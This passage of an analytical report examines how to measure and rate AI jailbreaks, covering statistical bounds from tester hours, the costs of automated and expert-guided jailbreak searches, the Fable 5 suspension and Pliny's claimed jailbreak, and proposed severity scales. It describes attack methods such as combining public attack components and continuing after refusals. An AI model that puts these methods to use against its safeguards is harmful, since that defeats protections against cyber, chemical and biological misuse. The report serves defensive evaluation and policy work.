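When testers find nothing, the hours they spent can still put a limit on how easy a universal jailbreak was to find. The usual calculation assumes that testers find universal jailbreaks at random, at a constant average rate of r per hour. The chance of finding none in T hours is then

e^(−rT).

If testers find universal jailbreaks at a true rate of r per hour, the chance that they find none in T hours falls to 5 per cent when rT is about 3. If the true rate were higher than 3/T, they would have had at least a 95 per cent chance of finding one. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In Cunningham and colleagues' final campaign, which tested the classifiers for Claude Sonnet 4.5, participants found no universal jailbreak in roughly 1,700 hours. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore three per 1,700 hours, or about one every 570 hours.

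| Hours without a find | Highest plausible rate (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 20 | One every 7 hours |
| 100 | One every 33 hours |
| 1,700 | One every 570 hours |
| 4,720 | One every 1,600 hours |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. Even at the bound, 570 hours would be an average, and some attackers would succeed sooner. An attacker who worked for 50 hours would have about an 8 per cent chance of success. If ten attackers each did this, the chance that at least one succeeded would be nearly 60 per cent.

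Testers differ in skill, so the assumption of a constant rate is wrong, and the error can be large. Suppose 100 people spend 17 hours each on a test, for a total of 1,700 hours. Two of them would find a universal jailbreak every 20 hours on average, and the other 98 would never find one. The two experts work 34 hours between them, so there is an 18 per cent chance that the whole test finds nothing. The organisers would then calculate a bound of at most one jailbreak every 570 hours, although a skilled attacker would need only 20 hours on average.

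People also learn as they work. Suppose a system takes 30 hours to understand well enough to have any chance of breaking it. A test in which 170 people each work for ten hours will find nothing, however many times the organisers run it. Seventeen people who each work for 100 hours might break the system, although the total is the same. Hours per person therefore matter as well as the total. The 183 active participants in Anthropic's first bounty spent 4,720 hours in total, an average of about 26 each. In its public demonstration of February 2025, nobody passed all the levels until the sixth day. The rate of discovery can also fall during a test if testers try their easiest ideas first and run out of them.

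A bound based on total hours therefore describes the average hour of that group's work. An organiser who wants a bound for skilled attackers should report the strongest testers' hours separately. If those testers spent 100 hours without success, the bound for people like them is one universal jailbreak every 33 hours. That is much less impressive than one every 570 hours, but much more relevant to the threat from skilled attackers.

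A single success is also weak evidence about the average search time. Under the same assumption, a first find after six hours fits any average from about 1.6 to 240 hours, with 95 per cent confidence. The comparison between ten minutes and seven hours is even less certain, because each time comes from a single search. If search times vary as much as the constant-rate model implies, the true ratio could be anything from barely above one to more than a thousand. Luck would seldom produce a 40-fold gap between equally strong systems, so the second system was probably harder to break, but 40 is a very rough estimate of how much harder. Having several experts work separately on each system would give a better estimate.

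### Computing

Automated attacks can replace expert hours, so the full cost of finding a universal jailbreak has to include computing. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's A100, a common data-centre processor, to run automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. A thousand of these processors would take about a month to do that much work. If each rented for $1.50 an hour, the total would be just over $1 million.

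OpenAI tested the best jailbreak from this search on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take hundreds of steps each. With the safeguards on, an attacker using the jailbreak completed 10 per cent of the tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack completed none. The search was therefore useful to the developer, but these results don't measure how often an attack designed after the repair would succeed.

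The total of 700,000 GPU-hours is also a better measure of OpenAI's effort than of an attacker's cost. OpenAI published the total computing it used, but not how much it had used when it found the best attack. If it found that attack after 7,000 GPU-hours, the discovery would have cost $10,500 at the same hypothetical rental price, and the search would have found nothing better in the remaining 693,000 hours. A more efficient search method could lower the cost further, while an outsider would lose time to blocked accounts.

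The institute's experts found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in hours, including some that completed long tasks. This shows that a very large automated search can miss things that skilled people with good feedback find quickly, which is another reason not to treat a large computing total as proof of strong safeguards. The two searches used different methods and may have faced different versions of the safeguards, so nobody can use them to convert GPU-hours into expert hours.

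### Money

FAR.AI's July 2026 comparison gives the discovery cost in dollars. Timm and colleagues ran the same 1,500 attacks on Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5. They built each attack from a set of 67 components, most of them adapted from public sources. Software combined the components at random for 1,000 attacks, and one experienced red-teamer chose the combinations for the other 500.

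Running every attack against all 360 requests on four models would have taken 2.16 million tests. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight requests per domain, which took 240,000 tests. Attacks that worked on at least half of these went on to 24 more requests, and those that again worked on at least half went on to the full set of 72. An attack with an 80 per cent success rate has only about a 1 per cent chance of failing the first screen.

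The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average of about $58 each, and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. The expert-guided search found 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini, raising the success rate from 6 to 77 per cent of attacks on Grok and from 2 to 46 per cent on Gemini. The expert-guided attacks mostly exploited the same weak points that the random search had exposed, so a developer can use a cheap random search to learn where its safeguards need work. Neither search found a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

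When the team made each of the 360 harmful requests up to ten times in plain words, without a jailbreak, Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, so the discovery cost for those 15 was zero. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

The $58 is the money FAR.AI spent on Grok in the random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the cost in Grok's weakest domain, cyber, at only $24. But an attacker needs one jailbreak rather than 63, and will want to know that it works. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimate the average cost of finding and confirming a single one:

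cost ≈ price per attempt × candidates tried × attempts per candidate.

They adjust the number of candidates to account for near-duplicates. Ten successful attacks point to ten weaknesses in the model if they are unrelated, but to roughly one if they are small variations on the same idea. They also assume that the attacker wants good evidence that a technique succeeds on at least three quarters of requests, which takes 103 tests. The table gives their estimates for an attacker who screens candidates with a shorter test first and for one who runs the full test on every candidate.

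| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |
| Biological | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 | Over $14,200 |

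A universal cyber jailbreak for Grok can therefore cost $24, $206 or $954, depending on the definition. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain under the first definition, but under the other two it is the most expensive of the four in which the search succeeded. The overall ranking of the models is more stable. When Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions, the dollar amounts changed, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

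These prices cover only model usage charges, not wages or the work of building FAR.AI's software, which the estimates assume the attacker already has. The announcement says that a simple search can find some of the components in about fifteen minutes, but Timm and colleagues also had to adapt them and write the programs that combine and grade the attacks. If that took 200 hours at $150 an hour, the first jailbreak would cost about $30,000 and the next one about $58. Anyone with a copy of the finished software would pay only the lower price.

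### The $14,200 bound

FAR.AI puts the cost at more than $14,200 in every domain for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The search had no successes against either model, so the formula would divide by zero. Timm and colleagues therefore apply the rule of three and calculate the cost as if the search could have found up to three. The result is a lower bound, not the total FAR.AI spent on these models. It is the same wherever the search found nothing, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it cannot show whether Claude is harder to break than GPT.

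Timm and colleagues say, with 95 per cent confidence, that an attacker following their method would have to spend at least $14,200. But their formula estimates an average, so a lucky attacker would spend less. If the average were exactly $14,200, an attacker who stopped after spending $1,420 would have about a 10 per cent chance of success.

FAR.AI's claim that costs vary more than a hundredfold also mixes two measures, comparing the simple average of $58 with a bound from the more careful formula. The careful formula gives a median cost across the five domains of $164 for Grok and $393 for Gemini. By that measure, the strongest models cost at least 87 times as much to break as Grok and 36 times as much as Gemini.

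The rule of three also implies that if none of 1,000 random combinations is a universal jailbreak, up to 0.3 per cent of all combinations could still be. Timm and colleagues put the number of possible combinations at more than 100 million, so about 300,000 could be universal jailbreaks. An attacker with a good way of choosing which combinations to try would not have to search at random.

Grading errors may have hidden some jailbreaks. When people checked a sample of answers, mostly from Gemini and an earlier version of Grok, they found that the automated graders had missed 58 of 246 successful jailbreak attempts, or 24 per cent. If the graders missed that share of every technique's successes, a technique that worked 90 per cent of the time would score about 69 per cent, below the three-quarters mark.

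The problem is worse in biology, where the graders missed 20 of 60 successes. At that rate, even a technique that always worked would score only 67 per cent. The misses cannot be spread that evenly, because ten expert-guided attacks did pass as universal for biology on the earlier Grok. Still, the failure to find any universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini is weaker evidence than it looks. The graders probably missed far fewer successes on the strongest models. FAR.AI checked their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and people found no successful jailbreaks in 100 sampled answers from each.

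### Why the institute could succeed where FAR.AI failed

FAR.AI calls its set of attacks a Minimal Standard. A model that fails is vulnerable to known, cheap attacks that other companies already stop with publicly described defences. FAR.AI says explicitly that passing does not make a model secure, and the model may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

The most important omission is adaptation. FAR.AI fixed its attacks in advance and excluded methods that change an attack in response to what the model does. The institute's experts could see the classifiers' labels and the safety reasoner's thinking, study each failure, and adjust their attacks. They also concentrated on cybersecurity, while FAR.AI spread its attacks over five domains. The two results are therefore consistent, even though the institute found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round and FAR.AI found none.

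The results for GPT-5.5 differed in the same way. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks produced no universal jailbreak, but an institute expert had earlier found one in six hours. OpenAI had updated the safeguards in between, which may account for some of the difference. At $150 an hour, six hours of work costs $900. FAR.AI's $14,200 bound for the later model applies only to someone who searches the way FAR.AI did, so an attacker with skill and information similar to the expert's might pay far less.

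The two tests are useful for different decisions. A government department choosing between models could reasonably reject one that anyone with FAR.AI's software can break for a few hundred dollars. To judge whether a model that passes that test can withstand a skilled criminal group, the department would need results from experts who adapt their attacks, preferably working both with and without inside information.

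### Attempts

Counting attempts avoids having to price an expert's time. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. Its chemical and biological misuse benchmarks cover 54 models and include single messages and longer conversations. Gray Swan writes the benchmarks itself, draws attacks from its public competitions, and keeps the test items private so developers cannot train on them.

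In some of the newest results, from November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a break rate of 5.7 per cent for chemical misuse and 6.2 per cent for biological misuse, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a rate of 1.4 per cent for chemical misuse. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 18 to break Gemini's chemical safeguards once and about 71 to break Astra's. The chance of at least one break in 50 attempts would be 95 per cent for Gemini and 51 per cent for Astra.

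Real attempts are not independent, because an attack that fails on one request will often fail on the next for the same reason. A short message and a long, careful conversation may also each count as one attempt, although the conversation takes much more work. The figures are better for comparing models under the same test than for predicting how long an attacker would take.

An average success rate also doesn't show whether any single attack is a universal jailbreak. Suppose a test uses 100 attacks on 100 requests each, and 140 of the 10,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 1.4 per cent. If most attacks succeed once or twice, none of the attacks tested is universal. But one attack could work on 90 requests, enough to pass FAR.AI's threshold for a universal jailbreak, while the other 99 share the remaining 50 successes. The success rate of the best single attack would distinguish these two cases.

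## How to rate a jailbreak that has been found

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026, and by Friday night nobody could use it. The US government had learned that Amazon researchers could get past some of the model's safeguards, and it responded with export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned on 1 July. In between, Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the bypass was, and the industry had no agreed scale for rating it.

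### The suspension of Fable 5

According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials on the Thursday night to share its findings. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. Sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed a way into parts of Mythos that threatened national security. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and went only to a few trusted partners for defensive work. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards might therefore give outsiders some of the capabilities Anthropic had reserved for those partners.

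The White House sent its letter at about 5:30 p.m. on Friday. The controls barred foreign nationals from both models, even inside the United States, which affected many of Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

With the bypass, Fable 5 found several software flaws and wrote one demonstration exploit. Anthropic reproduced all of these results with less capable models. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model built for speed and low cost, could write the exploit.

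Anthropic blocked the technique anyway, with the new classifier that stops over 99 per cent of attempts. If exactly 1 per cent of attempts got through and each attempt were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Anthropic says that what gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as one filter tuned to one technique, so the 99 per cent figure doesn't measure how well the classifier would block other techniques.

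The repair wrongly blocked more of programmers' harmless requests, though Anthropic did not publish how many. If it blocked one more in every 1,000, a programmer who sends 200 requests a day would lose one more request each working week. That loss is worth accepting to stop a dangerous jailbreak, but not if any other model would have answered the jailbreaker's question.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a newsletter article from July 2026, credits the centre with verifying the 99 per cent figure. Anthropic's post says only that the centre's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

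### How serious the bypass was

The government had reason to worry. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Classifiers kept that ability from the public, but within three days of the launch officials had a report that somebody had bypassed them. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set. Someone who holds this view would not be much reassured that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because a technique that worked on an easy request might also work on a hard one.

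Anthropic's comparison shows that other models can produce similar output, but it can't show how well the technique would work on harder tasks. To find out, testers would have to try it on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and weaker models cannot. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos and reached only one behaviour within the safety margin, but it does not say how many harder tasks it tried.

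Anthropic also showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She thought the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that defenders normally ask, and that every AI model needs to answer such questions for defenders to keep up with attackers. Her view should be treated with some caution because Anthropic chose her to read the report, but unlike most commentators, she had read the evidence.

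Moussouris goes further than Anthropic, which called the failure a borderline case but accepted that its safeguards should have blocked the request. If she is right that the model was doing what it ought to do, it would have been better to stop blocking such requests, and the new classifier was a step in the wrong direction.

Anthropic's critics objected to its conduct as much as to the bypass. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident", and that the government would not have acted if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. An official said the administration had spent hours early that Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. But a source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes to take the models down and gave no details of the threat. All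 of these people spoke anonymously, so it is hard to judge whether Anthropic ignored a clear warning or never got one.

The dispute's outcome fits the narrow reading of the bypass better than the broad one. The new classifier left Fable 5's underlying abilities unchanged, and a filter for one technique would hardly have reassured officials who still believed the safeguards had a general weakness. But the government also got other things, including a promise of earlier access to future models and their safeguards. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce. Lifting the controls was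 partly a political settlement, so it isn't clear evidence of how severe the bypass was.

### The claim by Pliny the Liberator

A separate dispute began shortly after the launch, when a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Pliny described using several AI agents together to extract information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny posted screenshots and what was allegedly the model's system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before any conversation.

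Anthropic answered that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. Pliny had instead got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models and leaves the classifiers working. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use found no sign that anyone had got dangerous material past the safeguards.

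Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 counts any adversarial prompt that gets around refusal training, and by that standard Pliny may well have had one. By Anthropic's standard, a bypass of one layer that yields nothing dangerous doesn't qualify. A severity scale makes the definition less important, because people can agree that something is a jailbreak and still give it the lowest rating.

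Anthropic also disputed the facts, saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs. If so, Pliny could easily have made an honest mistake, because the system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and someone collecting answers from several agents might not notice which model had replied. The alleged system prompt matters least. Anthropic ruled such leaks out of scope in its draft scale the following month, noting that it publishes its system prompts anyway.

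### Anthropic's draft scale

On 30 June, Anthropic proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks, and it published a fuller draft in July. It had worked on the idea with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and modelled the scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. The draft uses four scores to give a jailbreak a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) rating, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).

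Capability gain is how much more an attacker can do with a successful jailbreak than with the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public collections of exploits. The top score of 4 is for expert-level output, or output that makes experts much faster, where misuse would have severe consequences. Unreliable output scores lower. If a jailbroken model reports 50 flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs an expert to pick out the two.

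Breadth is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.

Ease of weaponisation measures how easily an attacker who already has the technique can turn it into a working attack. A high score means the attacker needs little skill with language models. Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, so the two scores can differ widely. For example, a professional hacker may learn nothing new from a jailbreak that anyone can paste into a chat window.

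Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. Techniques that are already public, or effectively public, receive the full score. A technique scores zero if it takes months of specialist work to find or if a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. SecurityBrief UK describes an intermediate level for techniques that a standard red-team effort would find.

Assessors add the four scores, and the total determines the provisional level. Anthropic says each level is several times more serious than the one below. If "several" meant four, a critical jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a low one.

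Addition may look like a crude way to combine such different things, but there is a reasonable argument for it. The harm to expect from a jailbreak depends roughly on a product:

expected harm ≈ gain × breadth × ease × availability.

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, so if each extra point means a factor is multiplied by a fixed amount, adding points is the right way to combine them. Anthropic does not give this derivation, but it does call the scale logarithmic in spirit.

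Adding the scores has two weaknesses. A zero makes a product zero but not a sum, so Anthropic needs a separate rule for capability gain. If a jailbreak scores zero on it, the assessment ends and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. Addition also gives a point for discoverability the same weight as a point for capability gain, and Anthropic offers no evidence that the two increase harm equally.

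Assessors may raise the provisional level but may not lower it. They might raise it for a jailbreak that cannot be fixed quickly, or for one that becomes much worse when combined with other unfixed weaknesses.

The draft illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model finding it that month, when no other tool could. The capability gain would be large and the jailbreak severe. If someone used a jailbreak to get a model to find the same flaw today, the capability gain would be zero and the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell.

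A jailbreak's rating needs a date because it can change even when the model and the technique stay the same. It can fall once other tools can provide the same help. It can also rise when somebody posts the technique online, so a jailbreak that was reported confidentially and scored zero for discoverability in June could get the full score in July.

The parties could have rated the Amazon bypass very differently by disagreeing only on the first score, capability gain. If Anthropic's tests were right, the gain was probably zero and the bypass was CJS-0. If officials had shown even a modest gain, the other scores would have counted, and some might have been high. Moussouris observed that the researchers asked questions defenders ordinarily ask, which makes the output look innocent but also suggests that the technique was easy to find and use.

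### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* calls it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft but reports no confirmation that Anthropic contributed to it. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

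The framework has four components, each scored from 0 to 3. Capability gain and capability scope measure severity, or how much damage the jailbreak makes possible. Ease of deployment and ease of discovery measure likelihood. The table describes the two ends of each component's scale as Tom's Hardware explains them.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond what existing models or tools offer | Attacks about as capable as those of a model without safeguards |
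| Capability scope | One action or target, with no way to adapt the technique | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber misuse, without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | A knowledgeable person has to steer throughout | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The total gives a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it sets both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A jailbreak that scores zero may still be harmful, but the developer should handle it through its usual policies and ordinary security ratings.

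A jailbreak can get the top score for scope, 3, without being universal in the sense of an external red-team test, because that score does not match any of the pass marks that testers use for a universal jailbreak. A technique that works on 60 per cent of requests to find vulnerabilities and 60 per cent of requests to write malware could score 3, yet it would fail FAR.AI's three-quarters mark in its cyber domain and both of Anthropic's all-or-nothing tests. A technique that worked on every request to find vulnerabilities but on nothing else would score below 3.

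Ease of discovery is one part of a jailbreak's rating. A technique found only after a long automated search, or only with a privileged account, scores zero on this part. That score is appropriate when the technique is first found, but it has to change as soon as the technique spreads, because later users do not repeat the search.

### Two invented jailbreaks

Two hypothetical jailbreaks show how the components combine. The first is a prompt on a public forum that gets a model to flood one outdated type of web server with traffic. A beginner can start the attack in a minute, but it works only on that type of server, and cheap black-market services already do the same job.

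A professional tester with a privileged account finds the second jailbreak after spending heavily on automated attempts. The jailbreak makes the model perform as if it had no safeguards. A novice can use the same technique to have the model find software flaws on its own or, separately, write malware. The tester reports the jailbreak privately, but someone publishes it six weeks later.

| Component | Narrow jailbreak | Universal jailbreak, private | Universal jailbreak, published |
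|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Capability scope | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total out of 12 | 6 | 9 | 12 |

Capability gain sets a ceiling on a jailbreak's rating. Without that ceiling, the narrow jailbreak would score half the maximum because it is popular, even though it achieves nothing useful. The published universal jailbreak has the highest possible total, so its rating must be critical. The private version's rating is less certain because Tom's Hardware does not give the totals at which the other ratings begin. But capability gain also sets a floor, so the difficulty of finding that jailbreak should not lower its rating much.

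Real cases will mostly fall between the ends of each component, where assessors can disagree in good faith. If a developer scores a jailbreak 1 on every component and an outside tester scores it 2, their totals are 4 and 8, so the second is twice the first even though neither judgement is extreme. The Forum plans to try the framework on different jailbreaks, according to Kumari's guide *Explained* in the Indian newspaper Business Standard. Having several people rate the same jailbreaks separately and publishing how often they agree would be especially useful.

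### When the baseline moves

Both scales measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. This makes sense for a developer deciding whether to fix a particular jailbreak, because blocking something every scanner already does would annoy defenders and barely inconvenience attackers. With a fixed baseline, developers would have to block more and more harmless work to restrict capabilities that were no longer rare.

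Treating the ratings as a measure of danger can mislead, because they compare a jailbroken model with the best freely available tool. Suppose that in 2026 a jailbroken model can complete 40 out of 100 hacking tasks and the best free tool can complete ten. Two years later, the figures are 70 and 65. The gain has fallen from 30 tasks to five, so a similar jailbreak would get a lower rating, and a chart of average ratings would show improvement even though attackers can do far more than before.

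A moving baseline can also give each company an excuse to do nothing. If two companies have equally capable models that anyone can jailbreak, each can correctly say that its own jailbreak adds nothing because attackers could use the other company's model. If only one company repairs its safeguards, attackers switch to the other's model. Attackers lose the capability only if both companies repair their safeguards, but neither has a reason under the scale to go first.

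Neither scale clearly avoids this problem. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", and according to Tom's Hardware, the Forum's baseline includes models with fewer safeguards. Assessors could leave out of the baseline any capability that attackers can get only by jailbreaking another company's model. The baseline would then consist of ordinary security tools, plain requests to commercial models, and open-weight models such as those in the Kimi family, which nobody can withdraw. Assessors could also keep a second score against a fixed baseline, such as the tools available at the end of 2026. The score against the current baseline would help them decide what to repair, and the second score would show whether attackers were becoming more capable.

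### Who gives the rating

Anthropic decided that the Amazon bypass was minor, that Pliny's was not a jailbreak of its safety systems, and that every other reported jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor too. It may have been right each time. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* offers some independent support, since its July tests found no universal jailbreak in the model. But a developer that rates its own failures has an interest in low ratings, and outsiders often lack the evidence to challenge those ratings.

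Outside testers describe the same difficulty elsewhere. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, co-wrote the AI Frontiers article on disclosure. FAR.AI tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, the article reports that developers listen to its findings but contest their severity. With a shared scale, the two sides would at least have to say which score they disagree about.

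Anthropic's rule against lowering a provisional level offers less protection than it seems to, because it applies only after the assessor has chosen the four scores. An assessor who wants a low rating can score capability gain at zero and stop there. It would help more to publish the reasons for that score, including which other tools the assessor tried and whether they worked on a plain request.

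Resilient Cyber argues that an independent body should take over the scale, because people would not trust software makers to run the scoring system for their own vulnerabilities. It prefers OWASP, a nonprofit known for ranking software security risks, which is developing a broader AI Vulnerability Scoring System. The author discloses that he is a founding member of that project, and Anthropic is also represented among its founders. His argument about trust holds even if his choice of organisation is open to question.

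Governments could also misjudge a jailbreak's severity. In June, US officials acted within about a day of hearing from Amazon and, if Anthropic's source is right, without telling Anthropic what the threat was. A person familiar with the matter described the result to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". If officials had to justify a severity level, they would find it harder to impose the heaviest penalty for a minor bypass, and companies would find it harder to dismiss a serious one.

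### What a cyber rating leaves out

Resilient Cyber uses the history of CVSS to warn against relying on severity scores alone. For years, US federal agencies set their repair deadlines largely by CVSS scores. The scores describe how severe a flaw could be, not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected system. The article cites research that found choosing repairs by severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced the score-based deadlines with a decision framework that takes such circumstances into account.

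The same jailbreak matters much less in a customer service chatbot than in a model that can change a company's live systems without human approval. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access to data, and not by the technique alone. A company that builds a product on someone else's model would therefore have to adjust the model developer's rating for what its own product can do. Resilient Cyber expects that most companies won't do this, because most never adjusted the ratings of software flaws.

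Security teams also have forecasts of which software flaws attackers will exploit in the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber reports that using these forecasts to choose repairs can cover the same risk with an eighth of the work. A comparable forecast for jailbreaks would need records of what people are trying on live models. Developers hold those records, so they would have to make the forecasts themselves or share them.

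Both scales also cover only cyber misuse, and neither would transfer easily to biology. Anthropic's draft gives its highest score for capability gain to output that helps experts, because a hacking attack that only impresses beginners is seldom a serious threat. In biology, Sharma and colleagues worried mainly about novices. A jailbreak that walked an untrained person through work any specialist already knows would score low for capability gain, although it might be what a developer most needs to prevent. A low score for ease of discovery should also count for less in biology, because a single success could kill a great many people.

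At least one other system does cover chemical and biological content. *JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) describes the Jailbreak Evaluation Framework from 0DIN, an AI security organisation, which also covers illicit drugs, genetic manipulation and copyright. Each scoring module measures how much prohibited content a model has produced, from 0 to 100, and these scores contribute to an overall score from 0 to 10. The overall score measures how completely the safeguards failed rather than capability gain. A single missing step that an attacker could find nowhere else might therefore score lower than a full answer copied from a library book, even though the copied answer gives the attacker nothing new.

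## How to decide on release and repair what is found later

A developer must decide whether to release a model without knowing which jailbreaks outsiders will find. Test results inform the decision, but someone still has to judge how much resistance is enough. After release, the developer needs a procedure for fixing vulnerabilities the tests missed.

### What the developers' own rules require

The best-known release policies are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model rated High for capability until the company has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model is rated High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. The next level, Critical, includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many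 well-defended systems without human help. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

Because OpenAI's promise concerns the risk that remains, a known universal jailbreak doesn't automatically stop a release. Similarly, Anthropic released Fable 5 while predicting that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak. It aims to work with its partners to find and fix the major jailbreaks before malicious people can use them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research paper by Google DeepMind researchers rather than a company policy, proposes a similar standard, under which a developer would justify a release by showing that the risk of misuse is "tolerably low".

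On this evidence, the companies ask for enough resistance to universal jailbreaks, but don't require that none exist. How much is enough is hard to define. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* complains that OpenAI's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". One manager could accept safeguards that an expert can defeat in six hours, another could insist on 600 hours, and both could claim to be following the framework.

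According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that overall risk does not increase. This is partly reasonable, because strict safeguards achieve less when attackers can switch to a less protected model. But judging whether the condition is met depends on an estimate of overall risk, which could be wrong.

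In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its unreleased model Astra came close to the Critical threshold. By 18 November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

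### From testers' hours to remaining risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) write one for a hypothetical developer. They start with the time testers need to defeat the safeguards, use it to work out how much the safeguards would slow an attacker down, and then estimate how much extra harm the model would cause.

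Experts first choose a type of harm and write a representative set of harmful requests. They assume the attacker is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and they count a project as an attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer the requests, and the developer plots each tester's successes against the time spent. The curve rises slowly and fairly steadily if the tester finds narrow jailbreaks, but stays flat for a long time and then climbs steeply if the tester finds a universal one.

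Account bans would interrupt the testing, so the developer measures their effect separately. It tells testers when they would have lost an account and adds the time needed to replace it to their total. A second team measures how long it takes to replace an account, and experts adjust that estimate for illegal methods the team cannot use. If a tester gets ten answers in 12 hours but would have lost three accounts, and each takes eight hours to replace, the developer records 36 hours.

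The next step turns these times into risk. For any one situation, the expected harm per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

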